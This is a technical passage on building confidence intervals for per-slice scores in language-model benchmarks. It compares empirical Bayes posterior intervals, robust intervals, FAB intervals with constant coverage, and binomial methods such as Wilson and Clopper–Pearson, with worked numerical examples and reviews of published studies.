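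| Questions | Direct interval | Posterior interval | Robust interval, using only the spread | Lowest possible average coverage of the posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ± 19.6 points | ± 8.8 points | ± 14.4 points | 88% |
| 64 | ± 9.8 points | ± 6.9 points | ± 8.1 points | 93% |
| 256 | ± 4.9 points | ± 4.4 points | ± 4.5 points | 95% |

The recommended version is narrower because it also uses the kurtosis of the true means, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the true means in the running example also have a kurtosis of 3, the worst case is much less severe, χ falls to 2.81, and the interval is plus or minus 7.0 points. The protection therefore adds little width when the true means look normal. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the robust interval is then at most 11.4% wider than the posterior interval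 for any weight above 0.1. But the kurtosis is hard to estimate from 40 noisy scores, because it depends on fourth powers, so one or two extreme slices can dominate it.

To compute the interval, an evaluator regresses the scores on any useful predictors, estimates the spread and kurtosis around the predictions, shrinks each score, and looks up the multiplier. Armstrong and colleagues provide software for R, Stata and Matlab.

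These intervals assume that the spread and kurtosis are the same for slices of every size and type, which evaluators should check. A multilingual benchmark could easily violate this assumption, because less common languages tend to have fewer questions and a model's ability may also vary more among them than among widely spoken ones. A single estimate of the spread would then be too small for the less common languages, making their intervals too narrow. As a check, Armstrong and colleagues suggest estimating the spread separately from similar units, though with 40 slices there are few similar ones to use.

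In their application, the robust intervals were much narrower than the direct ones. The data were estimates of how growing up in each of 595 US commuting zones affects a child's later income, and they were so noisy that the average weight was 0.09. For children from poorer families, the 90% robust interval averaged plus or minus $160 a year, against $643 for the direct one. The posterior interval would have been about plus or minus $100, but given the estimated spread and kurtosis, it could have missed the true effect 23% of the time on average instead of 10%.

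Armstrong and colleagues also simulated 24 combinations of noise level and distribution. With 100 units and 20 normally distributed observations in each, the lowest average coverage was 93.2% for the robust interval and 79.7% for the posterior interval. The robust interval's coverage fell to 87.8% when each unit had only ten observations from a strongly skewed distribution. This matters for benchmarks because the score of a small pass/fail slice is also skewed when the model passes nearly every item.

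Xie's simulations of eight distributions, with between 100 and 1,000 units, gave similar results. The posterior interval was typically the shortest, but its coverage could fall well below the stated level when the true means weren't normal and the data were noisy. The robust interval often covered more than the stated level and reduced width the least.

Xie proposes a third interval based on an estimate of the whole distribution of true means, and its coverage stayed much closer to 95% in the simulations. In theory, however, its coverage error shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the number of slices, and going from 40 slices to 1,600 only doubles that logarithm. For a typical benchmark breakdown, the robust interval looks like the safer choice.

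### Tests on AI benchmarks

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of the robust interval on language models in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They tested four small models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2b, Phi-3-Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B) on multiple-choice questions from twelve datasets. Eight datasets (HellaSwag, MedMCQA, MMLU, PROST, Toxigen, XNLI, XCOPA and part of BIG-bench) already had topics or tasks that could serve as slices. For the other four (ANLI, ARC, MathQA and Swag), they made slices by clustering questions with similar text. They also tested text generation on BIG-bench, SQuAD2.0 and TriviaQA. The number of slices ranged from 40 to more than 200.

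For each dataset, they drew a sample in proportion to slice size, with at least ten questions from the smallest eligible slices, and used it to estimate each slice's score on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared three estimates. The direct estimate was the slice's own score in the sample. The regression estimate was a prediction from boosted decision trees, based on the question text, the model's confidence in its answers, and indicators for the model and task. The empirical Bayes estimate shrank the direct estimate toward the regression estimate.

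On the multiple-choice data, the mean squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the regression. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. This is useful, but the reduction is well short of that in the running example, where shrinking halves the squared error. The regression tended to beat the direct estimates on slices of 15 questions or fewer and often did worse on larger ones, while the empirical Bayes estimates stayed close to whichever was better.

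When Fogliato and colleagues gave every slice the same number of questions, the median reduction in squared error across datasets was 19% with ten questions, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. With 50 questions, the regression on its own did 52% worse than the direct estimates. Most of the regression's predictive power came from the identity and confidence of the model being evaluated, and the text of the questions added little.

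The robust intervals were on average 20% narrower than the direct ones. The direct intervals reached their stated 95% coverage on every dataset, while the robust intervals averaged 90% or more on most datasets. Fogliato and colleagues call this near-nominal, which is a little generous, since an interval built for the worst case should average at least 95% coverage if its assumptions hold.

One likely cause of the shortfall is that each standard error came from the slice's own pass rate, which is unreliable with few questions. Ten questions are also too few for a score to be approximately normally distributed.

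BIG-bench was an exception to the gains in accuracy. On its text-generation tasks, the direct estimates had a mean squared error of 0.0010 and the empirical Bayes estimates had 0.0016, so shrinking raised the typical error from about 3.2 points to 4.0. The regression was far worse, at 0.0195. Most BIG-bench slices are large, so shrinking could help little, and a poor prediction could still add error. Shrinking with the right weight shouldn't increase the average error, so the estimated weights were presumably inaccurate. On the other two text-generation datasets, shrinking reduced the squared error by 55% and 21%.

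Fogliato and colleagues had similar success with image classifiers and an image-captioning model. Among datasets about people, such as criminal records and school grades, the regression alone beat empirical Bayes on two with fewer than ten slices each, where the spread is hard to estimate.

In an appendix, they warn that their intervals have the stated coverage only on average, and that practitioners who overlook this could draw unsupported conclusions, particularly when testing hypotheses about individual slices. They add that someone who cares about only a few slices shouldn't be minimizing the average error.

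*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) tested posterior intervals from a fuller Bayesian model. It estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types from a tenth of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. Average coverage was between 93% and 95% for every method. Shrinking toward a common mean barely reduced the error. Most of the improvement came from extra information, such as how many earlier models had answered each question correctly, and from grouping related task types. With the best predictor, the typical error fell from 8.2 points to 5.9.

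Kawano and colleagues' second dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They divided it into 63 slices by model and conversation type. In the quarter of slices with the least precise direct estimates, the direct intervals averaged 15 points wide and the posterior intervals 7. These slices also had the lowest satisfaction, so Kawano and colleagues note that the posterior intervals add precision where monitoring may need it most.

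Posterior intervals are also least trustworthy for small slices, whose estimates shrink the most toward the model's predictions. If true satisfaction in these slices is below what the model predicts, their intervals will tend to be too high. The study's coverage figures can't rule this out because they are averages, and for PRISM the average weights each slice by its share of the ratings, so the smallest slices hardly affect it.

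### Whether average coverage is enough

Hoff objects that posterior intervals are worst for the groups of most concern, such as students with low ability and counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in people's homes. Shrinkage tends to place the weak student's interval too high and the dangerous county's too low. This makes both problems look milder, so the student may miss out on help and the county on inspections.

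The robust interval reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the running example, the version that uses only the spread has 90% coverage for a slice two standard errors from the pool mean, 60% at three and 23% at four. The posterior interval's coverage at the same distances is 78%, 41% and 11%.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that some units will have poor coverage, and give three reasons why average coverage is still a sensible goal. One is that anyone who publishes shrunken scores has already allowed larger errors on a few unusual slices to get a smaller average error, so it is natural to make the same choice for the intervals. The two choices affect nearly the same slices. In the running example, shrinking increases the expected squared error of slices more than 8.7 points from the pool mean, and the robust interval has less than 95% coverage for those more than 8.1 points away.

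This is a good argument against combining shrunken scores with a demand for coverage in every slice. But it also gives an evaluator who can't accept poor coverage for the weakest language a reason to doubt that language's shrunken score.

They also point out that many people justify a 95% interval by saying that 95% of such intervals contain the truth. Intervals with average coverage do this in a table with many slices, provided the errors in different slices aren't too closely related. That may be enough for someone who reads the whole table. But if a reader looks up only the weakest topics, far more than 5% of those intervals will miss the truth.

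Their remaining reason is that guaranteeing coverage for every slice leaves little room to shorten the intervals. Pratt showed in 1961 that, when the standard error is known, an interval with 95% coverage for every true mean can be at most 15% shorter on average than the direct interval. In the running example, the interval can therefore be no narrower on average than plus or minus 8.3 points. This limit also applies to FAB intervals, which use the other slices while keeping constant coverage.

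The limit matters more for smaller slices. With 64 questions, the robust interval of plus or minus 8.1 points is barely below the floor, so giving up constant coverage gains very little unless the evaluator also relies on the kurtosis. With 16 questions, the floor is 16.7 points, while the robust interval is 14.4 and the posterior interval 8.8. Average coverage is therefore most tempting for the smallest slices, where the posterior interval is also least reliable for an outlier.

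Armstrong and colleagues offer a partial remedy for readers who worry about a particular type of unit. If the evaluator includes that type as a predictor in the regression, the intervals have the right average coverage within it. An evaluator could do this for less common languages. About 95% of the intervals for those languages would then contain their true means, though the interval for a particular language, such as Yoruba, might still miss.

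The choice should depend on how people will use the intervals. Average coverage suits decisions that use many slices together, where an error on one topic matters about as much as an error on another. For example, a team can use the narrower robust interval to get an overall picture of a model's strengths across 200 topics, or to decide which topics should get more questions next year. The robust interval similarly suits researchers who feed all the slice scores into a further analysis.

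Hoff's objection applies when a decision depends on one slice, for example when a developer decides whether to release a model in Yoruba or whether it refuses enough harmful requests in one policy area. These decisions need an interval with constant coverage, even if it is wider.

A public table, such as one in a system card, has to serve both kinds of reader, and its publisher can't know which row someone will rely on. It is therefore safer to print intervals with constant coverage for every slice. If the publisher also prints shrunken scores, it should note that their intervals reach the stated coverage only on average across slices and tend to make the weakest slices look better than they are.

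## Building intervals with the same coverage for every slice

A slice's interval can use data from the other slices and still have 95% coverage, whatever that slice's true mean is. In 1963 Pratt worked out which interval with this coverage is narrowest on average for a single normal mean with a given prior distribution. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, extended his method to many groups by estimating the prior from the data. They named the result FAB, for "frequentist, assisted by Bayes". A bad prior makes a FAB interval wider than it needs to be, but doesn't change how often it contains the true mean.

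### Testing every candidate mean

A confidence interval is the set of candidate values that a test doesn't reject. Suppose a slice in the running example scores 65%. If its true mean were 70%, then 95% of scores would fall between 60.2% and 79.8%. That range includes 65%, so the test doesn't reject 70%. If its true mean were 75%, the range would be 65.2% to 84.8%, which excludes 65%, so the test rejects 75%. Doing this for every candidate gives the direct interval, 55.2% to 74.8%.

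The direct interval's test divides its 5% error evenly, rejecting a candidate for the lowest 2.5% of scores and the highest 2.5%. Any other division also works. Let w(θ) be the share of the error that the test of candidate θ spends on low scores, and let α be 0.05. The test keeps θ when the score lies between

θ − z(1 − αw(θ)) × SE and θ + z(1 − α(1 − w(θ))) × SE,

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If θ is the true mean, the score falls below this range with probability αw(θ) and above it with probability α(1 − w(θ)). These always add up to 5%, so the interval has 95% coverage. The split can differ from one candidate to the next, as long as the slice's own score has no influence on it.

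### Choosing the split

Pratt chose the split that minimizes the expected width under the prior. An interval's width is the total length of the candidates that the tests keep, so its expected width is the probability of keeping each candidate, added up over all candidates. Making each test as likely as possible to reject minimizes that sum.

A test's chance of rejecting depends on which scores the evaluator expects. In the running example, the prior for a slice's true mean is normal with mean 80% and standard deviation 5 points, so the evaluator expects scores with the same mean and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Scores far above 65% are then quite likely, and scores far below it are very unlikely. The best test of the candidate 65% therefore allocates nearly all its allowed error to high scores. It rejects 65% whenever the slice scores above 73.2%, whereas splitting the error evenly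 between high and low scores would raise that threshold to 74.8%.

Yu and Hoff write Pratt's optimal split as

w(θ) = g⁻¹(2 × SE × (θ − pool mean) / τ²), where g(w) = Φ⁻¹(αw) − Φ⁻¹(α(1 − w)).

The share w is one half at the pool mean, falls toward zero for candidates below it, and rises toward one for candidates above it. The table gives the result for four candidates in the running example.

| Candidate true mean | Error spent on low scores | Error spent on high scores | Scores that keep the candidate |
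|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 70.2% to 89.8% |
| 78% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 65.5% to 86.5% |
| 75% | 0.01% | 4.99% | 56.8% to 83.2% |
| 65% | almost 0 | 5% | 26.8% to 73.2% |

A slice that scores 65% therefore keeps the candidates 65% and 75% but just loses 78%. The exact ends of the interval solve

lower end = score − z(1 − α(1 − w(lower end))) × SE,

upper end = score + z(1 − αw(upper end)) × SE.

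Each end appears on both sides of its equation, so a computer has to search for it. Pratt's version of the second equation is easy to solve by hand. With a pool mean of 80% and both τ and the standard error equal to 5 points, it becomes

upper end = [65 + 5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95 + Φ((65 − upper end)/5)) + 2 × 80] / 3.

Putting a guess of 77 into the right-hand side gives 77.9, and putting in 77.9 gives 77.8, where the value settles. The FAB interval is 56.8% to 77.8%, compared with 55.2% to 74.8% for the direct interval. For a slice that scores exactly 80%, the FAB interval is plus or minus 8.2 points, compared with 9.8 for the direct one.

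The interval for the low-scoring slice extends toward the pool mean because of how the tests of the values in between divide their error rate between high and low scores. The test of 75% assigns nearly all of its error rate to high scores, so it can hardly ever reject 75% because a score is too low. A score of 65% would rule out 75% under the even split, but not under this one. But the tests of low candidates reject a little sooner, which raises the lower end of the interval by 1.6 points.

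Well below the pool mean, each one-point drop in the score lowers the bottom of the interval by one point but the top by only a third of a point, so the interval keeps widening. It is wider than the direct interval when the score is more than 12.6 points from the pool mean, which is true of about three of the 40 slices.

### Estimating the prior from the other slices

Yu and Hoff say that many researchers are reluctant to specify a prior, and suggest that this is one reason few people adopted Pratt's interval. With many slices, the data can supply one. Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, set out the procedure for each slice in turn:

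1. Set the slice's score aside and estimate the pool mean and τ from the other slices. If the evaluator has useful predictors, fit a regression to the other slices instead.
2. Use these estimates to form a normal prior for the slice's true mean.
3. Compute the optimal split w for that prior.
4. Bring back the slice's own score and solve for the two ends.

With 40 slices, this means estimating 40 slightly different priors, which takes almost no computing time. Both papers refer to fabCI, a free R package that calculates the intervals.

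The proof of constant coverage takes only a few lines. Hold all the true means fixed and consider slice i. The other 39 scores determine the function w. If the questions in different slices are separate random draws, the score of slice i is independent of those 39 scores and so of w. Given w, the score still has a normal distribution around θᵢ with the same standard error. The interval misses θᵢ exactly when the test of θᵢ rejects it, and

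Pr(the test rejects θᵢ | w) = αw(θᵢ) + α(1 − w(θᵢ)) = α.

This probability is 5% for every possible w, so it is also 5% on average over the w's that the other slices might produce.

The proof doesn't require the true means to be normal or to come from any population, or the estimated prior to be accurate. If an evaluator mistakenly uses a prior centered at 60% for slices with true means of 80%, the intervals still have 95% coverage, but their average width is about 24 points, compared with 19.6 for the direct intervals.

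The guarantee also holds when the estimate of τ is bad. When the estimate is zero, as sometimes happens with ten slices, the posterior interval shrinks to a single point. The FAB interval for a slice that scores 65% instead runs from 56.8% to the estimated pool mean, say 80%. This interval is poor, but the method still has 95% coverage.

The proof requires the slice's own score to be approximately normal, with a known standard error. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) adapts FAB to proportions. When items have graded scores rather than pass or fail, the evaluator can estimate the standard error from the slice's own items and use the t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty. Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, drop the normality requirement, but their intervals are for one new observation, such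 as the model's score on the next benchmark item, rather than the slice's true mean.

Yu and Hoff also describe a way to pool the variance when it is the same in every slice. They divide the other slices into two sets, using one to help estimate the variance and the other to form the prior. With graded items in the running example, nine slices could join the slice in question to estimate the variance, leaving 30 for the prior. No slice is used for both, so the score, the variance estimate and the prior remain independent.

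If an evaluator estimates one prior from all 40 slices and uses it for every interval, each slice's own score influences its split, and the proof of exact 95% coverage no longer holds. Burris and Hoff accept this shortcut when there are too many groups for separate estimates to be practical, because each group then has little influence on the prior and coverage stays very close to 95%.

Computing time is rarely a problem for benchmarks, and a slice can considerably influence its own prior when there are few slices. Suppose nine slices have an average score of 80% with a variance of 50, and a tenth scores 65%. Including the tenth lowers the estimated pool mean to 78.5% and raises the estimate of τ from 5 points to 6.5. With 40 slices, the same outlier raises it only to 5.4. When computing time is a problem, Burris and Hoff suggest dividing the groups into clusters and estimating the prior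 for each cluster from the others. This keeps the guarantee and needs only one estimate per cluster.

### How much width this saves

In the running example, FAB intervals average plus or minus 8.6 points if the evaluator knows the pool mean and τ, and slightly more if they have to be estimated. That is 12% narrower than the direct intervals, the same gain as increasing each slice from 64 questions to 83. The saving depends on the size of the slices:

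| Questions | Direct interval | Average FAB interval | Saving | Posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ± 19.6 points | ± 16.8 points | 14% | ± 8.8 points |
| 64 | ± 9.8 points | ± 8.6 points | 12% | ± 6.9 points |
| 256 | ± 4.9 points | ± 4.5 points | 7% | ± 4.4 points |

Interval width falls more for smaller slices because the prior matters more when the data are noisy. But even with 16 questions the reduction is modest, and no prior could raise it above Pratt's limit of 15%.

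To see where the limit comes from, imagine an evaluator who guesses a slice's true mean exactly and builds the interval for that one value. Every candidate above the guess then spends its whole 5% on low scores, and every candidate below spends it on high scores. The one-sided cutoff is 1.645 standard errors, so the interval runs from 1.645 standard errors below the score to 1.645 above it, stretched if necessary to include the guess. When the guess is right, its average width is

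2 × (1.645 × 0.95 + 0.103) = 3.33 standard errors,

where 0.103 is the height of the normal curve at 1.645. The direct interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, and 3.33/3.92 is 0.85. No other interval with 95% coverage everywhere can do better at that true mean, since each of these one-sided tests is already the most powerful one possible.

Because width falls with the square root of the number of questions, a 15% reduction is worth 1/0.85², or 38% more data. That would be 89 questions instead of 64. (For 90% intervals, the same calculation gives a limit of 19%.)

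Hoff's example of a test on which each student answers 20 questions closely resembles a benchmark slice. With enough students, an analyst can estimate the average ability of everyone with a certain score as precisely as desired. But the interval for one student's ability can't keep narrowing unless that student answers more questions. Similarly, adding slices to a benchmark soon stops improving the intervals for the existing slices.

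Better predictors don't help much either once the prior is reasonably good. In the earlier example with two types of language, knowing the type nearly halved the squared error of the shrunken scores, but it raised the average FAB saving only from 12% to 14%.

A good predictor matters more when the groups differ greatly. Burris and Hoff simulated 49 areas on a grid, with a standard error of 1 for every area, and compared four ways of forming the prior. When one predictor explained most of the differences between areas, a prior that ignored it made the intervals only 0.4% to 0.5% narrower than the direct ones. Including it made them 2% to 13% narrower. No prior made the intervals wider than the direct ones on average, though 3% to 21% of individual intervals were wider.

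The reduction in width was larger with real data. Yu and Hoff analyzed radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, 82 of which had at least two measurements. The FAB interval was narrower than the direct interval in 77 of those 82 counties, and the direct intervals were 30% wider on average. FAB narrowed the intervals most in counties with few sampled homes and average radon levels. In the other five counties, which had moderate to large samples and less typical radon levels, the direct interval was narrower.

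Burris and Hoff repeated the exercise with 196 counties in Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and Indiana, and cut the average interval width by 23% to 26%. The greater reduction came from sharing information between nearby counties. Adding soil radium as a predictor made hardly any difference.

These reductions exceed 15% because Pratt's limit applies only when the standard error is known. In the radon studies, each county's standard error came from its own homes, sometimes only two. With two homes, the two-sided 95% multiplier from the t distribution is 12.7, and the one-sided multiplier is 6.3. A FAB interval near the center of the prior can approach the one-sided value, so it can be about half as wide as the direct interval. With three homes the multipliers are 4.3 and 2.9, and with 64 they are 2.00 and 1.67, almost the same ratio as for a known standard error. Counties with two or three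 homes have by far the widest intervals, so they largely determine the average.

With 64 questions per slice, FAB intervals should therefore be close to 12% narrower, as in the running example. The radon result is more relevant to slices with a handful of graded tasks, such as the six-task domains in the LLM council's benchmark. With six tasks, the two-sided multiplier is 2.57 and the one-sided multiplier is 2.02, so a FAB interval could be up to 22% narrower for a typical domain. But if the domains have similar variances, pooling the variances would bring the two-sided multiplier close to 1.96 and narrow the intervals nearly as much, without any prior for the means.

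When the variance is unknown, another method might give narrower intervals than Yu and Hoff's for some true means. *Constructing and extending n = 1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (2026) points out that their intervals are the narrowest only within a certain class.

Yu and Hoff also compared FAB intervals with posterior intervals. They treated each county's observed average and variance as the truth and simulated 10,000 new sets of measurements. The posterior intervals' coverage ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties. FAB intervals have 95% coverage in every county when the measurements are normal, as they were in the simulation.

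The FAB and posterior intervals were almost equally wide on average, at 1.60 and 1.61 on the log scale of the measurements, compared with 2.28 for the direct intervals. Constant coverage therefore added no width, partly because the posterior intervals used the same large two-sided multipliers as the direct ones. In the running example, where the standard error is known, constant coverage makes the intervals 25% wider than posterior intervals when there are 64 questions, and almost twice as wide when there are 16.

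### Intervals for unusual slices

A FAB interval is least useful for slices far from the pool mean. For example, the slice from the first section that scored 60% had a direct interval of 50.2% to 69.8%. Its FAB interval is 51.8% to 76.1%. This excludes the lowest 1.6 points of the direct interval but extends 6.3 points higher, so it is 24% wider.

The extra width makes it harder to show that a slice is weak. Suppose a developer requires at least 70% on every slice. For the candidate value 70%, the test behind the FAB interval allots almost none of its error rate to low scores. The FAB interval therefore lies wholly below 70% only if the slice scores below 41.8%, compared with 60.2% for the direct interval. Showing that a slice passes is slightly easier, since a score above 78.2% is enough instead of 79.8%. This makes the FAB interval a poor choice for a safety team looking for failures, even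 though its coverage is exactly the stated level.

A FAB interval excludes the pool mean for exactly the same scores as a direct interval does, because the split is even at that point.

Computing both intervals and reporting the narrower one lowers coverage, because the choice of interval then depends on the slice's own score. For a slice with a true mean of 65%, the FAB interval misses when the score is in the top 5% of its distribution, and the direct interval misses when the score is in the top 2.5% or the bottom 2.5%. An evaluator who reports the narrower interval uses FAB for high scores and the direct interval for low ones, so the total miss rate is 5% plus 2.5%, or 7.5%.

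A safer remedy is to choose a different prior before seeing the score. Cortinovis and Caron (2024), in *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions*, show that the interval's behavior for outlying scores depends on the tails of the prior. With a normal prior, the interval widens without limit as the score moves away from the pool mean. A Laplace prior, which has heavier, exponential tails, limits the width, but the interval stays shifted toward the pool mean however extreme the score. In the running example, a Laplace prior with a spread of 5 points would give very low-scoring slices an interval from 8.2 points below the score to 22.4 above it.

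If the prior has still heavier tails, which fall off as a power of the distance from its center, the interval returns to the direct one as the score becomes more extreme. Under such a prior, an extreme score is more likely to come from a slice that really is different than from unlucky questions. Cortinovis and Caron suggest the horseshoe prior as a default when the evaluator has no better information. It has a very tall peak at the center and power-law tails, and its scale is the standard error of the score. The table compares it with the normal prior in the running example.

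| Observed score | Direct interval | FAB interval, normal prior | FAB interval, horseshoe prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.2% to 89.8% | 71.8% to 88.2% | 71.7% to 88.3% |
| 70% | 60.2% to 79.8% | 61.8% to 79.9% | 61.7% to 79.9% |
| 60% | 50.2% to 69.8% | 51.8% to 76.1% | 51.4% to 74.1% |
| 50% | 40.2% to 59.8% | 41.8% to 72.7% | 41.2% to 64.7% |

Near the pool mean, the horseshoe and normal priors give nearly identical intervals, so the protection adds almost no width there. At 50%, the horseshoe interval is 23.5 points wide and the normal interval is 31. The horseshoe also makes it easier to show that a slice is below 70%, which takes a score below about 55%. This is still harder than with the direct interval, because the horseshoe interval returns to the direct one gradually.

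A heavy-tailed prior seems the better default for a benchmark breakdown, since evaluators care so much about the outliers. If a table is mainly meant to catch slices below some minimum, the direct interval is better still.

The single estimate to print beside a FAB interval is the posterior mean under the chosen prior, which is the ordinary shrunken score when that prior is normal. Cortinovis and Caron also prove that when scores are normally distributed, this estimate lies inside the FAB interval at every confidence level. A direct interval can exclude it. For example, the slice that scores 60% has a shrunken score of 70%, which is just outside its direct interval but well inside its FAB interval.

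### Scores that combine human and automatic grades

Many benchmarks use a language model as a judge because human graders are expensive. The judge can grade every answer, but its grades may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the bias with a smaller set of answers that people have also graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a version for pass/fail grades, in which the estimate is the judge's average score minus the average difference between the judge's grades and the human grades (judge minus human) on the smaller set.

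When the judge has graded a very large number of answers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the gap. Its squared standard error is approximately

(share of answers on which judge and people disagree − gap²) / number of human grades.

If the human and automated grades disagree on a tenth of the answers, combining 64 human grades with the automated ones gives a standard error of about 4 points. The human grades alone would give a standard error of 5 points for a slice with a true mean of 80%.

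Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, apply the FAB method to the gap. They center their prior at zero because they expect the automatic grades to be good overall, and they recommend the horseshoe prior in case the grades are badly biased.

Suppose a judge's average score for a slice is 86%, but on the human-graded answers its scores average 6 points too high, with a standard error of 4 points. Ordinary PPI gives an estimate of 80% and an interval from 72.2% to 87.8%. FAB-PPI with a horseshoe prior gives an interval from 73.3% to 87.1%, which is 12% narrower.

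They tested the method on simulated data and on scientific data about subjects such as proteins, galaxies and forests. When estimating averages, FAB-PPI gave narrower intervals than PPI with similar coverage. On gene data with heavily biased predictions, the horseshoe version did as well as PPI, while the normal version gave much wider intervals. But in a regression on census data with few labels, both versions did worse than PPI for one of the two coefficients.

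None of these tests used a language model benchmark, and small slices would be difficult for the method. Its coverage guarantee holds only as the numbers of human and automatic grades grow large, because it relies on the average gap being roughly normal. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), ordinary 95% t-intervals for pass/fail data covered the true mean only 72% of the time with 15 items. An interval for a gap estimated from 15 human grades could have the same problem, and no choice of prior would fix it.

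An evaluator with many slices could also base the prior for the gap on the other slices instead of centering it at zero. If the judge scores about 5 points too high on 39 topics, it probably does on the fortieth too. This would combine FAB-PPI with Yu and Hoff's procedure, but Cortinovis and Caron don't try it.

No published AI evaluation appears to use FAB intervals for its slices. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) cites FAB-PPI, but that method corrects automatic grades rather than sharing information between slices. Outside AI evaluation, *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) comes closer. It computes FAB intervals for 12 treatment effects in simulated experiments and reports the lowest coverage among the 12, which is the right check for a method meant to give all of them the same coverage.

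A similar test on a benchmark would take little effort. It would repeat the resampling experiment of Fogliato and colleagues with FAB intervals and report coverage for each slice instead of on average. The results would show whether the guarantee holds for real questions.

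## Keeping the coverage promise with pass/fail and dependent data

The proof that FAB intervals have constant coverage assumes that a slice's score is normally distributed around the true mean, with a known standard error. Benchmark data often violate these assumptions. A pass/fail score can take only a few values, questions made from one template tend to succeed or fail together, and the questions may come from a different population than the one the slice is named for. Any of these problems can reduce coverage to well below 95%, for direct intervals as well as FAB intervals.

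### Why the coverage of a pass rate jumps around

With 16 pass/fail questions, a model can get only 17 different scores, so a fixed rule can produce only 17 different intervals. Coverage at a true mean θ is the total probability of the scores whose intervals contain θ. When θ crosses the end of an interval, coverage jumps by the probability of the score that produces that interval.

Under the Wilson method, for example, a model that passes all 16 questions gets an interval starting at 80.6%. This interval misses a true mean of 80%, where coverage is 94.5%, but contains a true mean of 81%, where coverage is 98.0%.

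No fixed rule can hold coverage at exactly 95% for every true mean. When the true mean is 100%, the model passes every item and always gets the same interval, so coverage is either 100% or zero. Coverage can be exactly 95% everywhere if the evaluator adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of passes before computing the interval. But two people with the same results would then publish different intervals, which hardly anyone would accept. In practice, evaluators choose between coverage of at least 95% at every true mean and coverage that stays near 95% at most of them.

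### Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The *Wald interval*, the textbook one, is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score)/n). The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error implied by each candidate θ, and includes θ if the score is within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Its centre is roughly the score after adding two passes and two failures. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It includes θ if, were θ true, the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one and the probability of a result at least as high would both be above 2.5%.

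| Result on 16 questions | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 passes | 62.1% to 100.4% | 57.0% to 93.4% | 54.4% to 96.0% |
| 15 passes | 81.9% to 105.6% | 71.7% to 98.9% | 69.8% to 99.8% |
| 16 passes | 100% to 100% | 80.6% to 100% | 79.4% to 100% |

The Wald interval runs past 100% and then collapses to a point when the model passes everything. Its coverage is poor too, especially for slices where the model does well:

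| Questions | True mean | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| 16 | 95% | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| 64 | 80% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| 64 | 95% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

The normal approximation in the running example is therefore reasonable for a slice with 64 questions and a true mean of 80%. It is much worse for a slice of the same size where the model is nearly perfect, and nearly perfect scores are common in safety evaluations.

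In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested normal-approximation intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. This matters most when scores are broken down by category. Their example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

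Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which for y passes out of n takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + y, 1 + n − y) distribution. For a model that passes all 16 questions, the Bayesian interval is 80.5% to 99.9%. The simulation somewhat favors this interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they drew accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

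Averages can also hide a weakness of the Wilson interval. With 16 questions, its coverage drops to 84% for a true mean just above 98.9%, because a single failure then makes the interval miss the true mean. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, explains that exact intervals have at least the stated coverage at every true mean, while the shorter approximate ones have it only on average. The distinction between constant and average coverage therefore also applies within a single slice.

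Clopper–Pearson needs wider intervals to guarantee coverage. With 13 passes out of 16, its interval is 14% wider than Wilson's. According to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite et al., 2021), it has the shortest average length of all methods that guarantee the stated coverage on each side separately. A shorter interval with a guarantee therefore has to divide the error unevenly between the two sides, as FAB does.

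### FAB intervals for pass rates

Lei and Si extend FAB to pass/fail data in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*. They start from the Wald, Wilson, or Agresti–Coull interval (the last is the Wald interval after adding two passes and two failures) and replace the even split of the error with one that varies by candidate. The prior is normal on the log-odds scale, so no formula gives the best split, and a program has to search for it. For each candidate θ, the program tries many splits, finds the range of scores for which each split would keep θ, and chooses the split whose range is least likely under the prior. The interval is the longest unbroken run of candidates whose ranges include the observed score.

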